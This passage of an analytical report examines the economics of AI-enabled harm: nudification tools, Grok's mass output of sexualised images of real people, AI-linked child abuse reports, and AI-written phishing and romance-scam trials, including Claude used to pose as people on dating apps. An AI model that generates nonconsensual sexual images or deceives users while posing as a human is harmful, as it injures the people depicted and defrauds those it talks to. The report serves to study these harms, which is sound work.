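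Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that a targeted attacker reaches so few people that he has to pick ones who are worth more than average. Because wealth is concentrated, that excludes nearly everyone. In an example from *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

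Generative AI could change this arithmetic, because a language model can do some of the work that each victim used to require, such as reading a profile, writing a personal message and answering the reply. If a success is worth $1,000 and an attempt costs $50, one attempt in 20 must succeed for the attacker to break even. If the cost falls to $5, one in 200 is enough, and he needs a sign only about 50 times as common among good targets as among other people. Below 10 cents, he can make money by attacking everyone without looking for a sign, so an attack that used to be targeted becomes scalable in practice.

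Even when an attack works, the criminal still has to turn the result into money. Herley uses stolen bank passwords as an example. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they notice them, so a thief needs a "money mule", someone who receives the stolen money and passes it on by a route that can't be reversed. Each mule lasts for one or two transfers. Mules are harder to recruit than passwords are to steal, so stolen passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the balances in the accounts.

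Herley limited his argument to people who want money, so it does not cover a pupil who wants a fake nude of a particular classmate. Because the pupil has already chosen the target and has nothing to sell, making the picture is almost all the work. This is a targeted attack in Herley's sense, because each victim needs a separate picture, but it can still happen on a huge scale if hundreds of thousands of people each make one. Harm can therefore become widespread because a few people run scalable attacks or because a great many people each attack somebody they know. A safeguard that looks for accounts sending unusual volumes would catch the first group but miss the second.

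### How a technique grows or stalls

The models so far compare one cost with another and leave out time. Criminal techniques take time to spread, and many never spread at all. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs who face the same problems as the founders of technology companies. The main difference is that criminals can't raise money from investors, so they have to pay for growth out of profits. In a summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers compare this to running a start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall".

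*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes a six-stage framework. The stages are listed below in the paper's order, with the password thieves as an illustration.

1. Preconditions make the technique possible. Banks had to let customers move money online.
2. Barriers to entry, such as skill or equipment, keep people out. Somebody had to build a convincing copy of a bank's website.
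3. Pathways to scale let an early success grow. The same email could go to millions of people.
4. Bottlenecks slow the growth. Thieves ran short of mules.
5. Defenders are absent or can't keep up. Banks did reverse many transfers, which is why the thieves needed mules.
6. Saturation sets a ceiling, as offenders compete for the same victims or resources.

A tool that writes perfect copies of bank websites makes it easier to start stealing passwords, but it doesn't affect the supply of money mules, the people who move stolen money through their own accounts. If a gang can recruit 20 mules a month and each can make two transfers, it can empty 40 accounts a month, whether it has stolen 1,000 passwords or 10,000. More gangs may enter, but they will compete for the same mules and probably push up the price. The market could then saturate sooner, with more offenders but little extra theft.

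For much cybercrime, the barriers to entry had fallen before generative AI arrived. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of online criminal markets, explains that criminals have long bought ready-made tools and services from specialists, which makes it easier for beginners to start. *A “sophisticated attack”?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) describes a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire who copied a gift-voucher company's website and bought Google advertisements that placed his version above the real one. He made £6,000 in a week. The police later found that he had 12,000 credit card numbers and 197 PayPal accounts, which had received £323,000. Collier and Clayton consider the case ordinary. None of it required rare skill, though some techniques that beginners now use routinely did ten or twenty years earlier.

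The police and the judge nevertheless called the boy's fraud "sophisticated". Collier and Clayton argue that nearly everyone involved in such cases has a reason to use the word. Companies want to look unlucky rather than careless, the police want to explain failures or advertise successes, and security firms want to sell products. When the British internet provider TalkTalk lost customer records in 2015, it blamed very smart criminals. The attackers were teenagers using a method that had been known since before they were born. Calling such attacks sophisticated makes incident records more likely to describe amateurs as experts.

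Hughes and colleagues analysed a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and found that beginners got little from AI coding tools because ready-made scripts were already available. People who could already program used AI to check errors and replace reference sheets. The effects were clearest in areas that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots, and some romance scams. Hughes and colleagues also found that safeguards in commercial models and the saturation of criminal markets have limited the spread of new harms, which gives some support to the view that early precautions worked.

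The study covers the forums where small-scale offenders talk, and leaves out organised crime groups and states. A group that has found a profitable use for AI also has little reason to describe it in public. The evidence that beginners gained little is therefore stronger than the evidence for any conclusion about hacking as a whole.

### Where harm should grow fastest

Taken together, these models imply that a cheap tool will increase harm most when many people already want to commit the act, when the step it makes cheaper was the bottleneck, and when the remaining steps are easy. Generative AI has mostly made production cheaper, meaning the writing, pictures, voices and code that an act requires. Applied to the main types of misuse, the argument gives these expectations:

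| Act | People who want to do it | Main thing that held them back | Expected effect of cheap production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a fake sexual image of someone they know | Many | Skill in editing images | Large and fast growth |
| Defrauding strangers | Many | Work for each victim, and collecting the money | Growth until collecting the money becomes the limit |
| Spreading political falsehoods | Many | Getting people to see and believe them | Little growth |
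| Breaking into companies for money | Many | Skill | Little growth until tools supply the skill, then possibly a lot |
| Making a biological weapon | Very few | Knowledge, materials and laboratory work | Too few acts for the count to reveal a change |

The table was made with hindsight. People who have read about fake nudes at schools will tend to conclude that image editing was the bottleneck there, so a match between theory and outcome isn't strong evidence. The prediction of little growth is a better test, particularly for political falsehoods, because many informed people expected the opposite in 2023 and 2024. Rapid growth in harm where production had always been cheap would also count against the theory.

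The row on break-ins shows that this account is compatible with the idea that early models were simply bad at hacking, which is partly a claim about which costs had fallen. Under both explanations, skilled crime might not stay rare once people can buy the skill. In the invented example, ordinary people and experts were separate groups because only experts could earn large sums. If a tool supplied the expertise, a million people could consider an act that might bring in thousands of dollars, and the second factor in the formula could jump as sharply as it did for the $20 act.

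The counting formula is least useful for biological weapons. Attacks are so rare that even if a tool made them feasible for ten times as many people, there could still be none in most years.

### Do offenders really reason like this?

Becker wrote that his approach doesn't assume perfect knowledge or very fast calculation. A 15-year-old who makes a fake picture at midnight hasn't multiplied a probability by a sentence, but the prediction only requires that more people do a thing when it becomes easier, which few people would dispute. The failure to calculate matters more for punishment, because someone who doesn't know that an act is a crime, or doesn't think about being caught, behaves as if pf were zero. The boy in Lincolnshire was careful enough to spread his income over 197 accounts but left his records unencrypted on his computer. Impulsive offenders may be harder to deter with sentences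 and easier to stop with small obstacles, because the impulse may pass if they have to fill in a payment form and wait two days.

A more serious problem is that the gain can include any pleasure. If somebody does something difficult or risky for no money, an economist can always say that the psychic income must have been high, so no behaviour could contradict the theory. To make a testable claim about AI, a researcher needs evidence of demand that doesn't come from the act itself, such as what people paid or searched for before the tool existed.

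Curiosity and status also complicate the model. According to Hughes and colleagues, newcomers to hacking value friends and a sense of belonging as much as knowledge. Collier, Clayton and colleagues note in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* that accounts of the hacker subculture usually stress excitement and skill, although much of the work has become industrialised. If part of the reward is admiration for doing something difficult, a tool that makes it easy lowers the gain, g, along with c, and the number of offenders may hardly change. That might be one reason established hackers have been less enthusiastic about AI than outsiders expected. This explanation wouldn't apply to people who want only the result, such as a picture or somebody else's money.

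Some people who start misusing AI may also have given up another offence. Becker refers to evidence that offenders switch between crimes as the risks and rewards change. If a man who used to send abusive letters now sends fake images instead, the count of AI incidents rises while the number of people doing harm stays the same. When offenders switch like this, the rise in AI misuse overstates the rise in misuse of all kinds, though the images may hurt more than the letters did.

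The hardest objection to explaining these harms by latent demand is that a tool can create demand. The formula treats the number of people with a motive as fixed, but people discover what they want partly by seeing what is on offer and what others are doing. Hughes and colleagues discuss Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, whose image generator people used in early 2026 to make sexualised and violent images of real people. The company had promoted the generator as allowing sexual content with very few restrictions. Some of those users had surely wanted such images before, but others may never have thought of making them until the button appeared in an app they already used and they saw strangers' results.

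Total use can't separate people who already had a motive from people who got it from the tool, but the pattern over time might. If a tool only releases existing demand, use should rise quickly after the cost falls and level off once most people with the motive have found it. If the tool creates demand, use should keep growing while the cost stays the same, as each user's output gives other people the idea. If the tool then disappeared, people who already had the motive would mostly be left without a cheap way to act on it, as before, while people who got the motive from the tool would keep it and might look for a replacement.

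## Sexual images made without consent

The economic argument should apply best to fake sexual images of real people, because many people want them and making the picture used to be almost all of the work. Most of the evidence supports this, but several of the most widely quoted figures do not measure the number of fakes.

### From skilled producers to one photograph

Fake pornography of real people is older than the current tools. Reddit banned a forum devoted to it in 2018. MrDeepFakes, the best-known website for such videos, had more than 650,000 users when it shut down in May 2025 because a company it depended on stopped serving it, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

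*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) explains that the face-swapping software of those years took substantial technical expertise. Few people could make the videos, and most of the women in them were famous. Makers also needed extensive footage of the target, which exists for an actress but rarely for a private person. People without the skill could pay for a fake, and *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 1,700 paid services of that kind. It also counts more than 200 nudification tools that let a person with no technical knowledge make a fake from any photograph within minutes.

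In 2023, general-purpose AI models made it possible to create a fake nude of someone with just an internet connection and a single photograph, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. That year, girls in Australia, Brazil, Canada, South Korea, the UK, the US and several other countries found out that male classmates had turned their photographs into nudes. Prices start at about $1 an image, often after a few free ones, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026).

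In Becker's model, the cost of the act fell sharply, mostly because it now takes much less skill. If a would-be maker values his time at $10 an hour and used to need 50 hours of practice, his cost has dropped from $500 to little more than $1. His gain has probably not fallen with it, because a picture that was easy to make can humiliate somebody just as much. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined requests for fakes and online discussions about them, and found that people wanted sexual gratification but also, more fundamentally, power and control over the woman depicted. Many posted the images publicly to humiliate her.

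*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) comes close to providing evidence of latent demand, meaning people who wanted the images but did not have them. The researchers collected 282,154 comments from a long-running discussion on 4chan, an anonymous message forum, between June and November 2025. In 17,702 of the comments, someone asked other users to make an image. Only 62 of those requests (0.4%) received an image in reply.

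The software that sorted the comments probably missed some replies, because it tended to overlook labels rather than invent them. But even if it missed nine replies out of ten, more than 96% of the requests would have gone unanswered. The people asking may have been able to make the images themselves, since nudification tools were already cheap in 2025. Some may not have wanted to pay, and others may have distrusted the tools, since 30% of reactions to links to commercial products on the forum were negative. The requests therefore show a large unmet demand for free or better fakes, but not that everyone who asked was unable to make one.

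### Celebrities and private people

Cui and colleagues studied another part of 4chan for 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual fakes, about a third of them videos. Of all the fakes, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. This is what one would expect if the need for skill and footage had been protecting ordinary people.

The size of the change is less certain. Some of the earlier research examined MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities, so the comparison is partly between two sites with different rules. Cui and colleagues also used software to decide who was a celebrity, and it was right for 88 of 100 test images. By contrast, in the discussion that Medeiros and colleagues studied, users asked for celebrities in 6,098 comments and private individuals in 190. The share of celebrities depends heavily on which part of a forum a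 researcher examines.

Forums also contain only the fakes that people choose to post there. If someone uses a nudification website to make an image of a colleague, then keeps it or sends it to two friends, researchers studying 4chan will not see it.

### The trade

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 websites that let users turn photographs of real people into nude images or videos. Together the sites received more than 40 million unique visitors a month, including 9 million at the most popular one. Of the 163 sites that people in the UK could reach on 1 April 2026, only two checked that users were over 18.

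Fewer than 40 million people a month use these sites to make fake nudes. Some visitors only look, and anyone who visits two of the sites is probably counted twice. The list also includes face-swapping and general image-editing sites that lack protections against this use, and many of their visitors may have had harmless purposes. Still, if only one visitor in 20 made a single fake nude, the sites would produce two million a month.

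It is hard to say how fast the trade is growing. Fortune (2023) reported an estimate from Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, that 24 million people visited undressing websites in September 2023. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's total is about two thirds higher, but it used a different list of sites, which could account for the whole increase. Indicator, which follows the same leading sites over time, found that ten of them received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, only 4% more than six months earlier. One much-reported site had meanwhile more than doubled its traffic, which suggests that existing customers were moving between sites more than new customers were arriving.

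A plateau is consistent with the idea that the tools released existing demand. But platforms and governments also increasingly opposed the trade in 2025, which could have held back demand that was still growing.

The sellers do try to create demand. Indicator counted more than 25,000 advertisements for nudification tools on Meta's platforms in 2025, although the company had promised in June to crack down on them. Many services also pay commissions to people who bring in customers. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes a prominent service whose operators said its partners had earned $2.6 million this way, a figure Graphika could not verify. A study reported by 404 Media found 410,592 mentions of such tools online between June 2020 and July 2025, over 70% of them on X. Many came from bots, so the count is a poor guide to how many people were interested.

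Advertising seems to bring in few visitors directly. For the ten most popular sites on the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's list, display advertisements accounted for 2.7% of visits and social media for 3.6%. Direct visits, such as those from a typed address or a bookmark, made up 52.4%, and about a quarter came from search engines. Most visits therefore came from people who were looking for the site or had been there before. Those people could still have first found it through an advertisement, since someone who clicks on one and then returns directly ten times would add one advertising visit and ten direct ones.

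Scammers have noticed the demand too. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reported that some of the ads appeared to lead to services that never delivered the promised images. Such a scam makes money only if many people want the images.

The customers need no skill, but the sellers are better organised. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, small groups of connected operators often run many of the sites and share hosting and branding. They spread their businesses across countries, which helps them escape enforcement. Many display the logos of ordinary payment companies to gain customers' trust, then route the transaction through cryptocurrency intermediaries. They also rely on mainstream suppliers. For *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos reviewed 85 sites and found signs that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting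 or content delivery for 62 of them. Fifty-three let users sign in with a Google account.

The best revenue figures are for phone apps. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that the apps had been downloaded more than 705 million times and had earned $117 million, or about 17 cents per download. Many of them probably also do other things, such as ordinary photo editing, so both totals are upper limits on the undressing business. The Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) adds that the stores' search suggestions and advertisements sometimes steered users to such apps even though both companies banned them. By June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's searches no longer turned up such apps.

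### Grok

Even with a tool that costs a dollar, a person has to look for a dubious site, upload a photograph and often pay. In late December 2025 those obstacles disappeared for users of Elon Musk's social network X. Its chatbot, Grok, had an account there and would alter a real photograph at a user's request and post the result publicly. Users flooded the account with requests to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

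The newspaper found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, made a separate estimate for 29 December to 9 January. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows. The nonprofit then scaled up the result:

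12,995 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 65%, and 65% of 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

The 1.8 million and 3 million figures are closer than they look because the larger one also includes men and children. The nonprofit estimated almost two million for women alone, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

With a sample of 20,000, chance could shift the total of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain because it corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000. For both figures, the judgement of what counts as sexualised adds more uncertainty than chance does, since the category may include anything from a woman in a bikini to a far more explicit picture. The totals also do not show how many people were harmed, because users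 could alter one woman's photograph dozens of times and some images may show invented people.

Even so, Grok's three million images in 11 days come to about 270,000 a day, while Cui and colleagues found fewer than 600 a day in the part of 4chan they studied, which exists largely for this purpose. The forum's images were sexually explicit and many of Grok's were probably milder, so the counts exaggerate the difference in harm. But Grok's images appeared on a network where the women's friends and colleagues might see them.

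X restricted the feature on 14 January, although the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in photographs. The New York Times reported that the images provoked an outcry from victims and regulators around the world. Britain's technology secretary issued a statement about the tool, and by 4 February the Times article was among the documents of a US House hearing.

Latent demand alone does not easily explain the episode on X. Nudification sites had been available for years, so anyone determined to have such an image could already get one for about a dollar. Millions of images followed once that charge and a few minutes of trouble were gone. Those small obstacles had probably been holding many people back to some extent, but users probably also got the idea from seeing one another's altered photographs in a public stream. X restricted the feature after a little over two weeks,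 too soon to see whether use would have levelled off.

### How many people have been depicted

In a survey by Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said that somebody had targeted them with a deepfake nude, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*. There are about 21 million Americans of that age, so if the respondents were typical, roughly 1.3 million teenagers would say the same. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports of incidents at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims. The survey estimate for the United States alone is about 2,000 times that number, which suggests that few cases become public.

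Other surveys produce very different numbers. Lakatos cites one by Save the Children in Spain, in which one in five young people said they had been the target of a deepfake nude as a minor. UNICEF estimates that up to 1.2 million children in 11 countries have been victims of sexual deepfakes. These figures cover different countries and ages, so they can differ without contradicting one another. The Spanish question covered all of childhood, so a 20-year-old could report something that happened at 15, whereas a 13-year-old American has had much less time to become a target.

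Errors in surveys like these can go either way. A girl who doesn't know that a fake of her exists will answer no. Someone who has only heard a rumour of one may answer yes, and so may someone whose real photograph a classmate shared and claimed was fake. If 6% of respondents answered yes, and 2% of those who had never been targets did so by mistake, the mistakes would make up nearly a third of the positive answers.

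None of these figures gives the number of makers. One pupil can make images of 20 classmates, and several pupils can make images of the same girl. Website visitor counts are a poor substitute because they include people who are only curious. The claim that the makers are numerous is secure, but neither kind of evidence gives an exact count.

Young people are also asking for help more often. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, runs a helpline with the counselling service Childline for under-18s whose sexual images are online or might end up there. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The helpline only began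 asking about fake imagery in 2025, so some of the increase may come from children getting used to the question. IWF analysts confirmed that the imagery was illegal in 268 of the 2026 reports.

### Child sexual abuse material

In the United States, technology companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. The number of reports with some connection to generative AI was 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. News outlets and campaigners also use a 2025 figure of more than 400,000, which excludes 1.1 million reports from Amazon.

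Amazon had checked the data it collected for training AI models against a database of known abuse images. Its reports therefore concerned material that might end up in a model, not material anyone had made with one. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* gives the fullest account of the confusion that followed.

NCMEC's reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for very different reasons. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the box ticked, and Amazon sent 380,000 of them. Amazon told Bloomberg in January 2026 that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material and that it had set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little, so many of them may not have involved abuse material at all. Newspapers and senators had interpreted the total as a surge in AI-made abuse images.

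Companies scanning training data thus account for about three quarters of the 1.5 million. NCMEC sorts the 2025 reports as follows.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible abuse material in Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material in other companies' training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a written request | over 30,000 |
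| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, without a written request | over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |
| A connection with AI, but too little detail to tell what it was | over 133,000 |

Without Amazon's reports, the rows add up to about 330,000, which is 70,000 short of 400,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) puts the number of reports with too little detail at more than 200,000, which would close the gap. Either way, AI's role is unknown in a third to a half of the non-Amazon reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* combines three of the rows into 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI abuse material. That is the best available figure for misuse, but four fifths of it comes from the least clearly defined of the three rows, which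 covers altering or engaging with files.

Companies could not mark a file as AI-generated on NCMEC's reporting form until October 2023, so the figure of 4,700 for that year is probably too low, which makes the growth since then look steeper than it was. Companies also still miss many AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that reported files had marked only about 11,000. The staff labelled 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone, so AI-generated files were at most about 1% of the material they examined.

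One child's image can appear in many reports, so the number of reports is not the number of victims. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children depicted in AI-made abuse material whom investigators identified in 2024 and 2025. This number is a minimum, because identification takes police work and most reports lead to places outside the United States. In many cases, the offender was someone in the child's life. Some offenders also use AI to alter images of real abuse, or to blackmail children who have refused to send a picture.

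The IWF's figures are easier to interpret because its analysts look at the images themselves. In 2025 they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse (IWF, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, and 2,230 of those 3,440 fell into the most severe category in British law (The Star, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, 2026). The charity confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, so AI-made material was still a small part of its work.

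The economic model predicts a jump like the one from 13 to 3,440 in one year when something takes less effort or money than many people are willing to spend. Cui and colleagues similarly connect the number of videos on 4chan to improvements in tools for making short clips, which had also become much easier to use. The number of still images has continued to rise too. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF analysts found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025, and that girls appeared in 98% of those for which analysts recorded age and sex. These counts still depend on where analysts look, but not on how a company fills in a form.

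NCMEC is rebuilding its reporting system to allow more detail, but it told Pfefferkorn that companies decide what to include. It said Amazon and xAI, the company behind Grok, were already sending more useful reports in early 2026. If Amazon also stops reporting doubtful matches in its training data, total reports for 2026 could fall sharply while the number of people making abuse images keeps rising.

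## Fraud and spam

The economic account predicts that generative AI will increase fraud until the difficulty of collecting the money limits it, so the size of the increase depends largely on which parts of a scam AI makes cheaper.

### The steps of a scam

Most scams have five steps. The scammer finds people, makes contact, builds trust, takes a payment, and moves the money out of reach of the victim's bank and the police.

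For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting scams, in which a stranger befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. Crime syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, and most of the interviewees were low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. In one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, 87% made first contact and built trust. The other 13% took the payments, laundered the money, ran the technology and managed everyone else.

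| Step | What it requires | What generative AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people | Lists of addresses, or research on one person | Makes research on one person very cheap; lists were cheap already |
| First contact | A message, and an account that filters don't block | Writes a good message in any language; accounts still cost money |
| Building trust | Weeks of conversation | Can write most of the replies; live video is harder |
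| Taking payment | A fake website, and pressure at the right moment | Little so far |
| Moving the money | Bank accounts, money mules or cryptocurrency | Little directly |

AI therefore helps with the steps that use the most labour, and much less with the steps where money changes hands. It also saves little on things that were already cheap. One trafficking victim told the researchers that a replica investment site, with its source code, cost a little over $200 on a Chinese shopping site.

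### Why scam emails were absurd

Before language models, scammers had to carry on the long conversation with a victim by hand, which affected how they wrote the first message. In one familiar scam email, a stranger needs help moving a fortune out of Nigeria. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) looks at a website that collects such emails, where 51% of them named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. By then most readers connected the story with fraud, so it seems a poor choice for anyone who wants replies.

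Herley argues that the scammer doesn't want many replies. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a correspondence that takes work. An absurd story immediately puts off people who would otherwise take up two weeks of the scammer's time before becoming suspicious.

In Herley's terms, a person the scammer pursues is a true positive if they eventually pay and a false positive if they back out. Suppose a scammer emails a million people, 100 of whom could be talked into paying $2,000 each, and each conversation takes $20 worth of work.

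| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 10,000 | 200 |
| True positives | 80 | 50 |
| False positives | 9,920 | 150 |
| Income | $160,000 | $100,000 |
| Profit if a conversation costs $20 | −$40,000 | $96,000 |
| Profit if a conversation costs 10 cents | $159,000 | $99,980 |

With the absurd email, the scammer loses 30 paying victims but avoids 9,770 useless conversations. In this example, the absurd email earns more only if each conversation costs more than about $6. If a language model can hold the conversation for 10 cents, the plausible email earns more.

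Cheaper conversations raise the number of victims from 50 to 80, but the number of people drawn into a conversation from 200 to 10,000. Herley's model gives a similar result. In one of his cases, one person in 100 is worth attacking, a success gains nine times what a failure costs, and the scammer can tell a good prospect from a bad one nine times out of ten. The most profitable plan is to attack 1.6% of everyone, which reaches 34% of the people worth attacking. If an attack costs a tenth as much, the most profitable plan is to attack about 18% of everyone, which reaches 80% of the people worth attacking. Attacks rise about elevenfold, while the number of victims rises by a factor of less than 2.5.

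As generative AI lowers the cost of talking to potential victims, attempted fraud should grow much faster than losses. The old advice to watch for ridiculous messages should also become less useful, since scams no longer reliably look that way.

### Trials of machine-written phishing

A phisher usually has to persuade the target with a single message. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers, recruited around universities with the offer of a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers expected targeted marketing and didn't know that the researchers would track their clicks. They were randomly divided into four groups. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary phishing email, 54% for one written by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched, wrote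 and sent without help, and 56% for AI emails that a person checked first.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of 20 points between the AI and the experts. The experts also wrote one email to their whole group about joining a research project, while the AI wrote to each person about their own work. The volunteers had already given their university and field, which made it easier to research them.

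A good pretext can raise the click rate without any AI. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists an earlier experiment in which researchers sent imitation phishing emails to 7,225 students. On average 13.3% clicked, but 37.3% did when the email made a threat about course registration.

Heiding and colleagues' results on cost were clearer. Researching a target and writing the email by hand took them an average of 34 minutes across four targets. The AI system did the same work for about four cents.

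They also estimated what this would be worth to a criminal. They assumed that a successful attack brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a rate they borrowed from legitimate online marketing. The average income per email is then almost the same for the experts and the machine:

0.54 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.73

An expert can send two emails an hour, while someone who spends a minute on each machine-written email can send 60. Compared with working for an average Russian wage, the expert ends up $2 an hour worse off and the AI user $95 an hour better off.

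Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and so the steps that AI helps with least. Sixty emails would produce about 32 clicks. If the criminal needed ten minutes to follow up each click, the advantage would fall from $95 an hour to about $10.

In a later trial, Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of them (11%) clicked on a link. The trial included no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't show whether AI made any difference, and people who knew they were in a study about emails may have been more careful than usual. One of the twelve, a retired physician of 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam before his bank declined the transaction.

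Other studies suggest that machine-written messages are convincing. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated them as realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails, although they may judge an email differently when it arrives in a busy inbox. The survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a 2024 study of phishing emails that appeared to come from inside the victim's organisation. Those written by AI worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

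### Machines that build trust

Gressel and colleagues asked about AI in 34 of their interviews with scam syndicate insiders, from late 2024 into 2025, and all 34 insiders reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and copied out a reply, or had ChatGPT polish their drafts or translate them into languages they didn't speak. Some operations were testing whether one worker could use a model to chat with several victims at once.

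None of the insiders described a fully automated trust-building stage. They said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model through an API. Across all 145 interviews, insiders said that senior staff took over to get the money, since a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work.

To test whether a model could build trust on its own, the researchers recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of online relationships. Each volunteer spent a week chatting on WhatsApp with a human and an AI agent, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, without knowing that one was an AI. The agent made typing errors, waited before answering and started conversations itself. On the seventh day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed it for the AI and 18% for the human, a difference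 of about six people. They also gave the AI higher trust scores.

This is good evidence that a model can keep up a friendship for a week without being found out, but weaker evidence that a model would outdo real scammers. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, and the partners recommended different apps under different pretexts. The volunteers had agreed to talk every day, whereas many targets of a real scam never answer. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

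In April 2026 Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used Claude, Anthropic's model, to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as people on them, automating most of the conversation. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, to do what Claude couldn't, such as making live video calls and following users back on social media.

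The studio avoided the hardest steps of a romance scam by charging for the conversation itself. Users had a limited number of messages and bought more with in-app coins, so nobody had to persuade them to make one large transfer at the end. Each exchange resembled ordinary role-play, and in some that Anthropic sampled, the model stayed in character after a user mentioned serious illness or distress. Anthropic gives no figure for what users lost. It also compares the network with a 2025 case in which someone ran a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers.

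Two groups that Anthropic lists under hacking also committed fraud or prepared for it. One sold cheap access to Claude, secretly passed customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole the customers' login details. The other used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, get past the identity checks, and store the verified accounts for later. Criminals need accounts like these to move money, so automation may be starting to help with this last step of fraud too, although Anthropic does not report that the group used the accounts this way.

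Organised groups, rather than ordinary people with a cheap tool, run all of these operations. The workers in a scam compound may have little skill, but the syndicate that runs it is a sophisticated adversary, with managers, software teams and money launderers. Fraud on this scale depends on organisation, so it fits the argument from mass demand less well than sexual images do.

### A deepfake payment fraud

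AI can also help deceive one carefully chosen person. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer and asked for a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. According to the Hong Kong police, they were all fakes. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about US$25 million.

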